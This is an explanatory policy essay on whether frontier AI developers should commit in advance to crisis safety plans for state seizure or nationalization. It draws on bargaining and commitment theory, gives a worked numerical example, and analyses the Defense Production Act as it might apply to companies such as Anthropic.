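# Should AI Developers Commit in Advance to Safety Plans for War, Nationalization or State Seizure?

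## What a crisis safety plan is, and how a state could take control of an AI developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are the main American ones. Private shareholders own them, and the companies mostly decide what their models may do and who may use them. A war, a national emergency or a change of policy could end that arrangement. A government might use its contracts to pressure a developer, give it binding orders, seize its property or take over the whole company. A foreign army or an armed faction might also take control without legal authority.

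A crisis safety plan is a written plan for keeping safeguards working when a state takes or compels control of a developer. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep a model from causing serious harm. The model itself is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Unlike someone seizing a steel mill, someone seizing a model needs only a copy, and can leave behind the staff, monitoring and rules that surrounded the original.

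### How it differs from a company's safety policy

Frontier developers already have safety policies, but these are designed for dangerous model capabilities, not for a state takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how they generally work. The company names certain dangerous capabilities in advance. When a model shows one of them, the company reports it to its own governance bodies or to the authorities, tightens its safeguards, or halts deployment or development. Each of these steps requires the company to be in charge of its own models. After a state takeover, testers may need an official's permission to see the model, and the executive who would have ordered a halt may no longer have the authority to do so.

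A developer's private strategy is another kind of document. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lays one out as a rough playbook for an imaginary responsible company called "Magma". The playbook is not presented as enforceable and does not apply directly to governments.

Hastings-Woodhouse comes closer to a crisis safety plan. The paper assumes that the US government has centralized the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) in one project under its direct control. It takes no position on whether that would be wise, but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Most of the proposals are organizational. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or block the training of new models. Staff who saw a danger could file a formal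 dissent that someone has to resolve, and a surrogate would speak for them to keep them anonymous. A separate division would maintain response plans for stolen weights, threats of military action and attempts by people inside the project to seize power. Because the paper starts from a government project, it leaves out the days when a company is changing hands, when much of a crisis safety plan would have to be carried out.

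The *trigger* is the event that puts a plan into force, such as the arrival of an order to surrender weights. An *escape clause* is a stated condition under which the signer may suspend a commitment, usually with terms for resuming it. A *precommitment* is a choice made now that makes it harder or more damaging to choose differently later. A contract with penalties may qualify, but an internal memo with no means of enforcement does not. A *resistance commitment* is a promise to refuse or contest an unsafe order, or to disable the model in response. A *handover commitment* is a promise to transfer control in a way that keeps safeguards, records and expert staff in place. One plan may contain both, but it has to specify when each applies, because engineers who have disabled a model cannot also hand it over in working order.

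### Seven forms of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats state control as a continuum, with formal seizure at the extreme end. Points along it differ in who holds the model, who authorizes its release, who controls access to it and who has the final say over its use. The forms below are ordered from weakest to strongest control.

| Form | What happens | Effect on safeguards |
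|---|---|---|
| Contract pressure | The state threatens to end or withhold business unless the developer changes its terms | Usage limits go first, since they exist only on paper |
| Access restrictions | Officials decide who may use a model, or delay its release | Safeguards keep running, but the company loses the decision on release |
| Priority orders | The developer must fill government orders before its other business | Government work can crowd out safety work |
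| Equity stakes | The state acquires shares, with or without votes | No immediate effect; votes can later strengthen or weaken them |
| Requisition | The state takes or uses property such as data centers or weights, normally for payment | The property moves; the people who ran the safeguards may not |
| Nationalization | Ownership or full control of the company passes to the state | The state inherits every safeguard and can drop any of them |
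| Hostile capture | A foreign power, an armed faction or people acting outside the law seize the developer | Everything outside the weights probably fails, and the captors can try to train out the rest |

This ranking is by how much control each method gives the state, which does not always match the danger to safeguards. Contract pressure ranks lowest, but officials can use it directly against a usage limit, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 when it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. An equity stake brings the state much closer to ownership but may change nothing in a model for years.

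Government stakes in companies have nonetheless become common. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the US government owned shares in 40 companies by November 2026. The first was the chipmaker Intel, where a 9.9 percent holding made the government the largest single shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion for it came from grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. Klaassen calls the stakes bids for control without an exit strategy. Talks about similar deals have included AI developers. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump would meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, and that no legal mechanism for doing so existed. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that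 OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake.

Priority orders, which the Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes, can also come close to nationalization. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Act to claim so much computing power that private frontier training stops, even without taking over a company. Whether this would work in practice is contested.

A Cairo Review essay calls China's approach state steering. Beijing can already influence its developers through model registration, security reviews, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels, so it has less need to seize them, and a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers it depends on. A war or acute crisis over Taiwan might lead it to take more control, but according to the essay, tighter licensing and direct administrative instructions would probably come before any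 expropriation. A crisis safety plan triggered only by a change of owner would not cover most of the actions either government is likely to take.

### What can fail when control changes

A model loses some of its protections as soon as it enters a government's own systems, even if the government has not taken over the developer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national-security users. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, live monitoring that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. In Claude Gov, the only monitoring is a tool that records a risk score for each prompt. The tool cannot intervene,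 and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

So the developer's monitoring can end under an ordinary contract, and a change of wording can remove the usage limits. Trained behavior is harder to remove because it is part of the model's weights, but a government could still force the developer to change it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes a government that wins a contract without usage limits, finds that the model still refuses some military requests, and compels the company to retrain it until the refusals are gone. jhallard, who wrote the piece and spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, calls the scenario a thought experiment. It shows a route a government could take, but gives no indication of how likely one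 is to take it.

In the same scenario, safety staff leave early. Three or four key people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, whose job is to make models behave as intended. They have strong convictions, can afford to leave, and have seen the state override their work. Government money later brings classified projects, and security clearances divide the remaining staff, so a safety researcher may still be employed but have no access to the model that matters most. Much of what these people know was never written down, and the government can't obtain it by issuing an order. jhallard also suggests this problem may shrink because companies will depend on fewer people as they automate their research, but a government would then also have fewer resignations to fear.

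The copying of weights is harder to undo than a resignation, because the original owner may have no control over the copy. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has deployed (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The district court later treated Anthropic's lack of any back door as undisputed. A takeover could, however, protect the weights better against foreign spies, even as it put more copies in government hands. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

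Another question is who may order a shutdown. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision, according to the Cairo Review, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. Advance planning can at least speed up communication, though a fast warning is of little use if the person who receives it doesn't know whether they may act. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

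### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed *soft nationalization* as a model of how the state would take control of AI developers. State control would grow through contracts, orders and access rules while ownership stayed private. They thought it unlikely that the government would gather all frontier research into one secret program, as many people then pictured when they spoke of a second Manhattan Project.

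They argue that private American companies lead the field and will probably be among the first to build AI with transformative capabilities, that such AI will affect national security and the balance of power, and that the US government puts military and technological superiority near the top of its priorities. They conclude that the government will take more control over these companies as its worries grow. The government could use any of the thirteen sets of policy levers they list, including oversight, limits on customers, clearance rules for staff, security requirements and shareholdings. Each set ranges from light regulation to something close to command. They expect the government to pick a combination that is strong enough for the situation and also legally, politically and practically feasible. They think it will turn to full nationalization only as a last resort, because the companies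 are enormous, their AI work is entangled with the rest of their business, and control over military uses does not require ownership.

Critics objected early on that these legal and financial obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a normal technology, and that a government would find a way around them if it came to believe superintelligence was close. No event since then has tested this objection.

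Events have favored Cheng and Katzke on the main point. The government has used procurement, restrictions on access and talk of shareholdings, but the developers remain privately owned. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release, and rejected a licensing system. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" and predicts that it will move from visibility to conditional permission, and then to operational integration with defense and intelligence agencies.

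The model fits events less well in three respects. First, government control has not grown steadily. A 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests to the government, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Second, the government has not always chosen feasible means. A federal court held in August 2026 that its blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful. Third, Cheng and Katzke expected Washington by default to avoid steps that would hold back American AI research, which is hard to reconcile with penalties that, in the court's words, threatened to "cripple" a leading American developer. The model predicts the direction of government control well enough, but it is less useful to planners in anticipating how the government will act, because its actions have been abrupt and improvised.

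### The 2026 argument over public ownership

Several writers and politicians now want the state to go further and own the developers, for very different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for using the Defense Production Act to seize them without compensation. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction held by a few oligarchs, and sees control of it as a question of sovereignty.

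In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan E. Sanders propose that if the two companies fail financially, the government should split each in two and run the research side like a national laboratory and the computing side like a water or power utility. They would also cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. This could make it harder to keep safety staff through a transfer, unless jhallard is right that the researchers who matter most are already rich and care more about the mission.

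Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that it judged harmful to the public. The President would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In a crisis, the commission could vote to keep a company's safeguards or to remove them.

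Adam Thierer rejects all of this, including equity stakes and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, harming competition, innovation and free speech. He says broad taxes and generally applicable regulation can deal with the risks.

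The Cairo Review argues that control will keep growing whoever owns the shares, and that the real contest is over whether the developer, the cloud provider or the government decides when a model is safe to release. The events of 2026 support this view better than the others, because that year's confrontations were over usage terms and access, and no American developer changed owners in them.

### Write it, publish it, be bound by it?

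Whether developers and governments should commit in advance to safety plans involves three separate questions, and a person can answer each differently.

The first question is whether AI developers should write a plan at all. Supporters fear that companies will keep their autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention, which the Cairo Review describes as the American risk. Opponents fear that a handover plan would make a takeover easier and therefore more likely.

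Supporters of publishing the plan argue that employees, judges and incoming officials cannot rely on a plan they have never seen. Opponents reply that a published plan would show a hostile government or a thief which people and systems to target first.

People disagree most about whether a plan should be binding. Some want it to serve only as guidance, because nobody can foresee the crisis. Others want developers to bind themselves to resist unsafe orders, while others want them bound to an orderly handover. Still others think the state must bind itself by statute, as with the board that Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to empower. They doubt that a company's promise would hold against a government determined to override it, and jhallard's working assumption is that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law.

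## Theory: when binding yourself in advance helps and when it backfires

A government that can rewrite the law can override almost any promise a developer makes, but a promise made in advance can affect whether the government decides that overriding it is worthwhile. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises since the 1950s, mostly in wage talks, central banking and constitutions. Their work explains why an actor may gain by giving up some of its options, and why doing so sometimes leaves everyone worse off.

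### Why fewer options can be an advantage

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's limit, so he wouldn't believe a flat refusal to pay more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

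The buyer gains only if the seller knows about the bet and cannot get it canceled. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third person a small sum to release the buyer. If the seller has also bound himself to take no less than $19,000, neither can compromise and they lose a sale that both wanted.

Threats are harder to make believable, because the person making one usually doesn't want to carry it out. If a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour and management refuses to pay, the strike hurts both. The threat works only if the union has made backing down impossible, or worse for itself than striking. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law to say that the union then leaves management the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. A developer that rigged its servers to erase its weights when soldiers broke in would leave that chance with the government.

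Unlike a threat, a promise is something the other side wants kept, and it may need an enforcer before anyone will rely on it. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay. An orderly handover needs promises from both sides, because the government also has to keep the safeguards running afterwards.

### Plans that stop being optimal

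*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do badly by making the best available choice at every moment. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People will build because they expect this protection, and the government will then provide it. Announcing beforehand that there will be no levees doesn't help, since everyone can see that the government will change its mind once the houses are up. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent* because it is best when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

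A two-period model shows where the loss comes from. Society's welfare S depends on people's decisions in each period, x₁ and x₂, and on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂. People choose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be. By the second period they have already chosen, so the government picks whatever π₂ is best given x₁. A government choosing the whole plan at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, which adds a term to its calculation:

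(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how far people's early decisions respond to the later policy. The bracket measures how much those early decisions matter for welfare, both directly and through later decisions. If neither is zero, a government that chooses afresh in the second period will do worse than one that can commit to the best plan.

Both kinds of commitment in a crisis safety plan have this problem. A developer may want officials to believe that it will never cooperate in a takeover. But once officials arrive, the developer's safety staff may protect the public best by helping them, because a chaotic transfer is more dangerous than an orderly one. Officials can foresee this and discount the threat. The government, in turn, can easily promise to keep safeguards while it still needs the developer's help. Once it has the model weights, records and staff,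 it may see a safeguard that blocks a military use as nothing but an obstacle. A developer that foresees this has less reason to prepare a good handover.

In a close parallel, Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers might choose a constitution that stops them from expropriating the rich, because people save more when they expect to keep their savings, and the extra capital raises wages. They generally recommend a rule simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from it, with a slow procedure for changing it, such as a two-year delay. But they would make the rule hard to change "in all but emergency situations." That exception, though small for a tax rule, would cover almost every case that matters in a crisis safety plan.

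### Binding yourself and binding others

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding. According to his *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), people bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or avoiding learning that they exist. Ulysses was guarding against his own later wishes, whereas Schelling's house buyer wanted to change what someone else would do. Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) treats these nonstrategic and strategic uses as separate. A developer might have both purposes, since it may fear its own weakness under pressure as well as the government's intentions.

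Elster came to doubt that self-binding explains much of politics. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (Elster, 2000) to his second book on the subject, he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics try only to bind others. He finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. Elster adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The same suspicion applies to a developer's board that signs a resistance commitment, because most of the burden falls on later executives, on the engineers who would have to disobey an order, and on a government that never agreed to it.

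Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, adds that no commitment based on rules is ever fully credible. For example, Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids changes to certain other articles, but legislators could amend Article 79 itself. He also describes three trade-offs. The more credible a commitment is, the less likely anyone is to make it, because whatever makes it hard to leave also makes it hard to enter. The more someone needs a commitment, the less likely it is to solve the problem. And the more independence an outside enforcer has, the more easily it can abuse its power. A trustee with authority to shut down a frontier model would be a strong enforcer, but would also be one more person who could use that power to extort a country.

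### Rules with a way out

A policymaker who creates an institution by decree can usually abolish it by decree. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains that some institutions survive anyway because they have an audience, such as voters, investors or other governments, that notices a breach and can punish it. This punishment is called an *audience cost*. Voters can punish hard, but they seldom know enough to tell whether a breach is justified. Specialists can tell but have less power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, depended on both audiences. It regularly missed its published money-supply targets, explained why to experts, and kept its reputation, while the wider public was ready to punish a government that let inflation get out of control.

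Lohmann also summarizes a model that she published in 1992. A policymaker appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than the policymaker does, and can dismiss or override the banker but suffers a loss for doing so. The banker ignores political pressure in ordinary times but gives way in extreme circumstances, just enough to make dismissal not worthwhile, so no banker in the model is ever dismissed. If developers behave similarly, a government may get much of what it wants without taking over any of them, and the absence of seizures would be weak evidence that they had kept their independence.

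Her other design principle is the *Sollbruchstelle*, a German engineering term for a part meant to break first under stress, which protects the rest of the machine and is cheap to fix. A developer could apply this by deciding in advance which safeguards to give up first. For example, it might accept a temporary change in which military customers it serves while keeping its incident monitoring and the security of its model weights.

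### Five conditions for a commitment that holds

This work suggests five conditions that a crisis safety plan should meet:

1. **A clear trigger.** Once a threat has failed to deter, Schelling argues, both sides would like to avoid carrying it out, and they will use any vagueness as an excuse. "A written order to transfer weights" is a usable trigger because people can see whether it has happened. "Undue government influence" leaves everyone free to argue.

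2. **Someone other than the promiser who can enforce it.** The US Congress passed a law in 1985 to balance the budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if it missed its targets. According to Sánchez-Cuenca, it exempted crucial programs, later loosened the schedule, and ended 1991 with a deficit of $265 billion. Congress was policing itself. An enforcer also has to be out of reach of pressure from either side, or they may do what the house seller did and buy a release.

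3. **An escape clause with terms of return.** A rule with no exceptions may break for good in its first real emergency. Countries on the gold standard could leave it and come back. For a safety plan, the terms would have to settle who can suspend a safeguard, for how long, and who checks that it is running again.

4. **A bearable cost of compliance.** Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, say that policymakers hold back from strong commitments largely because breaking them is so costly. Keeping a promise can be ruinous too, and a developer that would go bankrupt by honoring one will probably break it. Schelling's suggestion is to divide a large threat into small steps, each cheap enough to carry out.

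5. **Prior knowledge of the promise among all parties.** To Schelling, a commitment that the other side doesn't know about is a needless loss of flexibility. The officials who might give an order need to know what will follow, as do the employees who would receive it and whoever is supposed to enforce the plan.

These conditions partly conflict. An escape clause gives people something to argue about when the triggering event occurs, and a developer is less willing to sign if an enforcer can impose real penalties. The conditions also come from settings in which the parties mostly expected to keep dealing with each other. A government that has decided on seizure may not care about its reputation with the company it is seizing.

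### Resistance makes a takeover costlier; handover makes it safer and cheaper

A resistance commitment is meant to deter a takeover by making officials expect greater drawbacks and fewer benefits from it. Its weakness, like that of all threats, is that carrying it out may be the worst outcome for everyone. The developer may also lack the means to resist. Certain advanced chip-making machines can reportedly be disabled remotely, but Anthropic has no such switch for the models it has deployed with the Pentagon. Announcing a plan to build one could itself be dangerous. According to Schelling, the best defense against a threat is to act before the other side makes it, which here would mean officials seizing the developer before it installs the switch.

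A handover commitment reduces the damage if a takeover happens. Documented safeguards, retention terms for expert staff and a tested procedure for transferring control all make an accident less likely. But because they also remove some of the government's reasons to hesitate, such as the fear of acquiring a model that none of the remaining staff understand, they may make a takeover more likely.

### A worked example

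Committing in advance can help or backfire, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would gain V from taking over a developer, and V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The takeover would also bring losses from lawsuits, lost staff and political damage, and it might cause an accident with a loss of 100. The state acts if V is greater than the takeover losses plus the expected loss from an accident.

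With no plan, the takeover cost is 60 and each takeover has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident, so the expected accident cost is 20. The state takes over if V is above 80, which happens 20 percent of the time, so the overall chance of an accident is 4 percent. The table compares this with two handover plans, both of which lower the takeover cost to 40.

| | Takeover cost | Accident risk per takeover | State acts if V exceeds | Chance of takeover | Overall chance of accident |
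|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 60 | 20% | 80 | 20% | 4% |
| Good handover plan | 40 | 5% | 45 | 55% | 2.75% |
| Poor handover plan | 40 | 10% | 50 | 50% | 5% |

The good plan makes a takeover almost three times as likely but still reduces accidents. The poor plan halves the danger of each takeover but makes takeovers two and a half times as common, so accidents increase.

To find the break-even point, let *p* be the accident risk per takeover under a plan that lowers the takeover cost to 40. The chance of a takeover is 0.6 − *p*, so the overall chance of an accident is *p*(0.6 − *p*). This equals the original 4 percent when *p*² − 0.6*p* + 0.04 = 0, and the relevant solution is about 0.076. The plan therefore has to cut the accident risk per takeover from 20 percent to below about 7.6 percent before it prevents more accidents than it causes.

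Of the 35-point rise in takeovers under the good plan, 20 points come from the lower takeover cost. The other 15 come from the added safety, because a state that expects fewer accidents has less reason to avoid a takeover.

The answer changes if the state ignores accidents, as it might in a war, and acts whenever V exceeds the takeover cost. With no plan, the chance of a takeover is then 40 percent and the chance of an accident is 8 percent. With the poor plan, a takeover is more likely, at 60 percent, but the chance of an accident falls to 6 percent, so even that plan helps. A handover plan is worth more when the government is reckless, because fear of an accident wasn't deterring it anyway.

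Resistance has the opposite effect. Suppose a commitment to resist raises the takeover cost from 60 to 75. A state that counts accidents now takes over only 5 percent of the time, and the chance of an accident falls from 4 to 1 percent. A state that ignores accidents still takes over 25 percent of the time. If resistance also makes those takeovers more dangerous, for example because the people who ran the monitoring have left, the public would be worse off than with no commitment once the accident risk per takeover exceeds 32 percent.

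The most important thing missing from the example is abuse of power by whoever takes control. A government or a faction could use a seized model to spy on its opponents or to stay in office, and safeguards against accidents may do nothing to prevent this. The good plan lowers the risk of an accident by 1.25 percentage points but raises the risk of a takeover by 35 points. If abuse is as harmful as an accident, the plan does more harm than good once more than about 3.6 percent of takeovers lead to abuse (1.25 divided by 35). That threshold is low, though nobody knows what share of takeovers would lead to abuse.

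The example also assumes that a developer left alone never has an accident, which makes takeovers look worse than they might be. And it includes only one kind of takeover, although a government can get much of what it wants through contracts and access rules.

### Three objections to making a plan

The example partly supports the fear that a plan will bring on the takeover it prepares for, since a handover plan that is merely decent increases accidents. But a developer can try to make a takeover safer without making it easier. It could promise to cooperate fully only after a court order or an act of Congress, and to contest anything less. If that kept the takeover cost at 60 while the risk of an accident during a takeover fell to 5 percent, the chance of a takeover would be 35 percent and the overall chance of an accident 1.75 percent. Even if the risk during a takeover were 10 percent, the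 overall chance of an accident would fall to 3 percent. This answers much of the objection about accidents, but takeovers would still be more common than with no plan, so the worry about abuse remains. The approach also depends on courts and legislatures still working in the crisis.

A published plan could help an attacker mainly through details such as who holds the access keys, where the backup weights are, or which engineer can restart a monitoring system. A commitment can work without making these public. Lohmann argues that good institutions disclose different things to different audiences, and a developer could publish its triggers and obligations while showing the technical details only to its enforcer. Some facts protect people better when everyone knows them. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock, so robbers know that threatening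 the driver is useless. A developer could likewise announce that no single employee can release its weights, if that is true.

The hardest objection to answer is that a plan may bind a developer to the wrong action. A rule that looked wise in peacetime could stop it from helping to defend its country. *Binding the Self* (2023), an article on the ethics of binding oneself in advance, argues that a person's earlier decision has authority over a later one only if the earlier decision better expresses values she still holds. A company's earlier decisions have a weaker claim to that authority, since its owners, staff and purposes can all change. Sánchez-Cuenca accepts commitments that make democratic government possible, but finds it hard to justify those that put particular outcomes beyond voters' reach. A private board's promise to disable a model that the army relies on is even harder to justify.

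An escape clause partly answers this objection. So does binding people to a procedure, such as a written order, a judge's review and a fixed date for restoring safeguards, while leaving the final decision to public institutions. A legislature could go further and make refusal lawful. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza's view that ministers obey their king when they refuse an order that breaks his own established laws, as Ulysses' comrades obeyed him by leaving him tied up. Under such a statute, an engineer who refused to remove a safeguard would be following the law rather than a company's policy.

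None of this settles what to do when the people giving orders may have no right to give them. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. During a coup or a disputed election, two people could each claim to be the lawful authority and give a developer's staff opposite orders. A promise to cooperate with "the government" would leave the staff unsure whom to obey.

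## What governments can lawfully take or compel

Staff who receive an order in a crisis need to know whether it is lawful, which in the United States depends mostly on what it requires. The President can easily make a company serve the government before other customers, or stop the company from leaving the country. Making it build a different product is legally doubtful, and seizing it would normally take an act of Congress. President Trump has argued that existing law is enough to rein in AI, but *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such laws have never been tested on frontier models.

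### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. In 1953 it renewed only three of the Act's seven titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It let the other four lapse, including the powers to fix prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and requisition property, so a president can't use the Act to seize a data center.

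Title I is the strongest remaining part of the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides it into two powers. The first lets the President issue priority orders, and agencies regularly use it, including for software. The second goes much further, letting him both make a company accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used allocation since the 1950s, so its limits are largely untested.

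Title I does not cover employment contracts, so an order that binds a developer can't make its researchers stay. A handover plan therefore has to rely on pay and persuasion to retain safety staff.

Title VII lets the government demand information, and the 2023 order on reporting safety tests relied on this power. It also lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors, who may then use the agreement as a defense against antitrust claims. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Trump made a finding in those words for munitions in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Developers could ask for the same procedure to agree on a common crisis safety plan. This would address a weakness of plans that one company makes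 alone, because a government that meets resistance from one developer can turn to a rival that has promised nothing.

### Grounds for refusing, and the penalties

Under Commerce Department regulations, a priority order must contain a rating, a delivery date, the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the recipient has to comply, so a phone call from an official doesn't qualify. These requirements give a crisis safety plan a clear trigger that a company's lawyers can check in minutes.

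The recipient normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 for the highest rating, although emergency orders can have shorter deadlines. Under section 700.13 of the regulations, a company may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which could cover a powerful model that a developer has kept for internal research. But the Commerce Department can override all of these grounds, so they would not protect a company from a determined government.

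A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the possible prison term matters to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. If the company still refused, it would be in contempt, and a judge could keep raising the fines.

Another provision says that a company owes no damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This weakens the kind of precommitment that Schelling's house buyer made. Suppose a developer signed a contract to pay a charity $1 billion if it removed a certain safeguard. If it removed the safeguard because of a Title I order, it would probably owe nothing, and officials who knew this would have no reason to take the contract seriously.

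### Renewal

Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). As of December 3, party leaders were still negotiating a year-end package to keep the government open and pass the annual defense bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

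A lapse in the Defense Production Act (DPA) would not be unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A developer would be unwise to rely on a lapse, since Congress can revive the Act in a day. The Act's provisions on industry agreements and liability protection have no expiry date.

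A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the rest of the Defense Production Act until September 2031 and allow the President to use Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The new condition would restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are in force. The bill would also stop the government from using the Act to build up a stake of 15 percent or more in a company. The present law does not mention buying shares, but the Pentagon relied on it in 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in the mining company MP Materials. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national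 defense to subsidize industries they favor.

### Three demands on a developer

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein's analysis of the threat depends on whether the Act lets the government compel a company to supply something it doesn't already make, and whether a particular demand amounts to a new product.

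A government that demands faster access to the same model is placing an ordinary priority order, and a developer has almost no legal basis for refusing it. The model keeps its safeguards.

**The same model without usage limits.** Officials could argue that Claude without usage limits is not a new product, because only the contract changes, not the weights or capabilities. They could also rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President chooses. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service, that it sells Claude to no one without them, and that a buyer who rejects them is rejecting its regular terms of sale. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

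A developer can strengthen or weaken its position long before any order arrives. Each exception it grants makes the unrestricted model look more like something it already supplies. For example, Anthropic would struggle to argue that live monitoring is an essential part of Claude when it already provides Claude Gov without monitoring that can intervene. A company that wants to defend a limit should put it in every contract.

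The developer has a better case against having to supply a retrained model without safeguards, since that looks much more like a new product. Baker reports that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things the companies don't normally produce, but he argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and it recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

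The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a statute that only fills procedural gaps, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making the company express values it rejects. No court has settled whether training a model is protected speech.

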